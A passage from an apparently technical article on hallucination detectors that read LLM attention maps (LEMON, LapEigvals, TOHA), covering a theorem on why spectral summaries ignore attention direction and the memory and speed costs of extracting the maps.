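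LEMON keeps more detail by recording which window of output attends to which earlier window, so it could in principle respond to a link between two particular phrases. But it merges the prompt into one node and averages the remaining weights on it, so it cannot distinguish a claim that attends to its supporting sentence from one that attends to an unrelated sentence. It removes weights below 0.1 before averaging, so the remaining weight in many heads is probably the attention sink at the start of the prompt.

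CodeTD, the recent detector of faulty code by Voronkova and colleagues, also treats attention maps as graphs and each weight as a force between two tokens. LapEigvals shows that accurate detection would not confirm that interpretation.

### The theorem about direction

Attention has a direction, since "herself" can attend to "Anna" without "Anna" attending to "herself". Dahlem and colleagues prove that a large class of summaries cannot register it. They first divide each weight by the square root of the total attention that the receiving token gets:

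Mᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ / √dⱼ, where dⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

The transpose of this matrix, Mᵀ, swaps its rows and columns, which reverses every link. The theorem covers any summary that depends only on the singular values of M or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ) / 2. Every such summary has the same value for M and Mᵀ.

Reversing the links in a matrix M doesn't change its singular values. These are the square roots of the eigenvalues of MMᵀ, and reversing the links turns this product into MᵀM, which has the same eigenvalues. The symmetric part doesn't change either, because M + Mᵀ and Mᵀ + M are the same sum. For example, a two-token matrix whose only link has strength 1 and goes from the second token to the first has singular values 1 and 0, as does the matrix with that link reversed.

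The theorem assumes that M is square, so it applies to attention among the tokens of one text, not to attention from a translation to a separate source sentence. It also assumes that the summary uses only the listed numbers, so it need not hold for a summary that also uses the order of the tokens. The theorem concerns only the direction of the links, and a summary in this class can still measure how asymmetric they are.

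Ignoring the direction of links loses less information than it might seem in models that generate text, because every link runs from a later token to an earlier one and its direction is known in advance. Dahlem and colleagues also tested whether a measure of asymmetry helps to detect hallucination. Adding it to their other measures raised the AUROC by 0.012 on average over 15 combinations of model and dataset, and by 0.089 in the best case. This measure has the same value for a matrix M and its transpose Mᵀ, so the test does not show what direction itself would add.

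They list LapEigvals among the detectors that the theorem covers because its features come from symmetrised matrices, but the published formula uses the one-sided map directly. If we reverse every link in the Oslo example, each token receives a total weight of 1, and the eigenvalues change from −0.30, −0.10, 0.05 and 0.00 to 0.00, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.15. A summary that ignored direction would give the same four numbers in both cases. The same objection applies to their claim about the lookback ratio, which depends on the weights a token gives, not those it receives. The theorem is correct, but it does not seem to cover either detector.

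Eigenvalues and singular values also do not record which token is which, because their values are the same however the tokens are numbered. This loss is more damaging for anyone interested in token relations. If "Anna" and "hurt" swapped all their incoming and outgoing links, "herself" would then attend mainly to "hurt", but the eigenvalues and singular values would stay the same. Detectors that the theorem does not cover can keep some of this information. TOHA, which Dahlem and colleagues mention as an example, compares how the response's part of the graph connects to the prompt's part.

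### Getting the attention maps

All these detectors need attention weights, which software rarely keeps after the model computes them. For a text of 4,096 tokens, each of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 attention maps has about 16.8 million entries, or about 17 billion in total. At two bytes per entry, the maps take up 34 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's parameters. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the memory needed.

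A detector can avoid most of the memory use of storing attention maps by extracting its features one layer at a time and discarding each layer's maps afterward. A detector that runs while the model is writing needs even less memory, because each new token adds only one row to each map. At 4,096 tokens, the new rows for all 1,024 heads take up about 8 megabytes.

Attention detectors can also slow a model down. The fastest attention programs, such as FlashAttention, compute the weights in small blocks, use them immediately to combine the value vectors, and never store a complete map. To obtain the weights, a developer has to switch to slower code or write a special version. *LEMON* reports that monitoring Llama-2-13B added 6 to 8% to the time per token, depending on the version. In the faster version, the detector itself took only 0.3 of the 2.6 extra milliseconds, and extracting the weights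 and updating the graph took the rest. These times come from a single text, and the overhead could be higher for long documents because the work per token grows with the length of the text.

Outsiders cannot get attention maps from closed models, so they have to use a separate reader model.

Some newer architectures produce fewer attention maps. Jamba, a language model from 2024, uses ordinary attention in only one of every eight layers. The others are Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a running summary and compute no softmax weights. LEMON could average over the attention layers alone, but it and LapEigvals were tested only on standard transformers. One can rewrite some of the replacement layers as a table with one number for each pair of tokens, but these numbers may be negative and need not sum to 1, so a cut-off such as LEMON's 0.1 would no longer mean the same thing.
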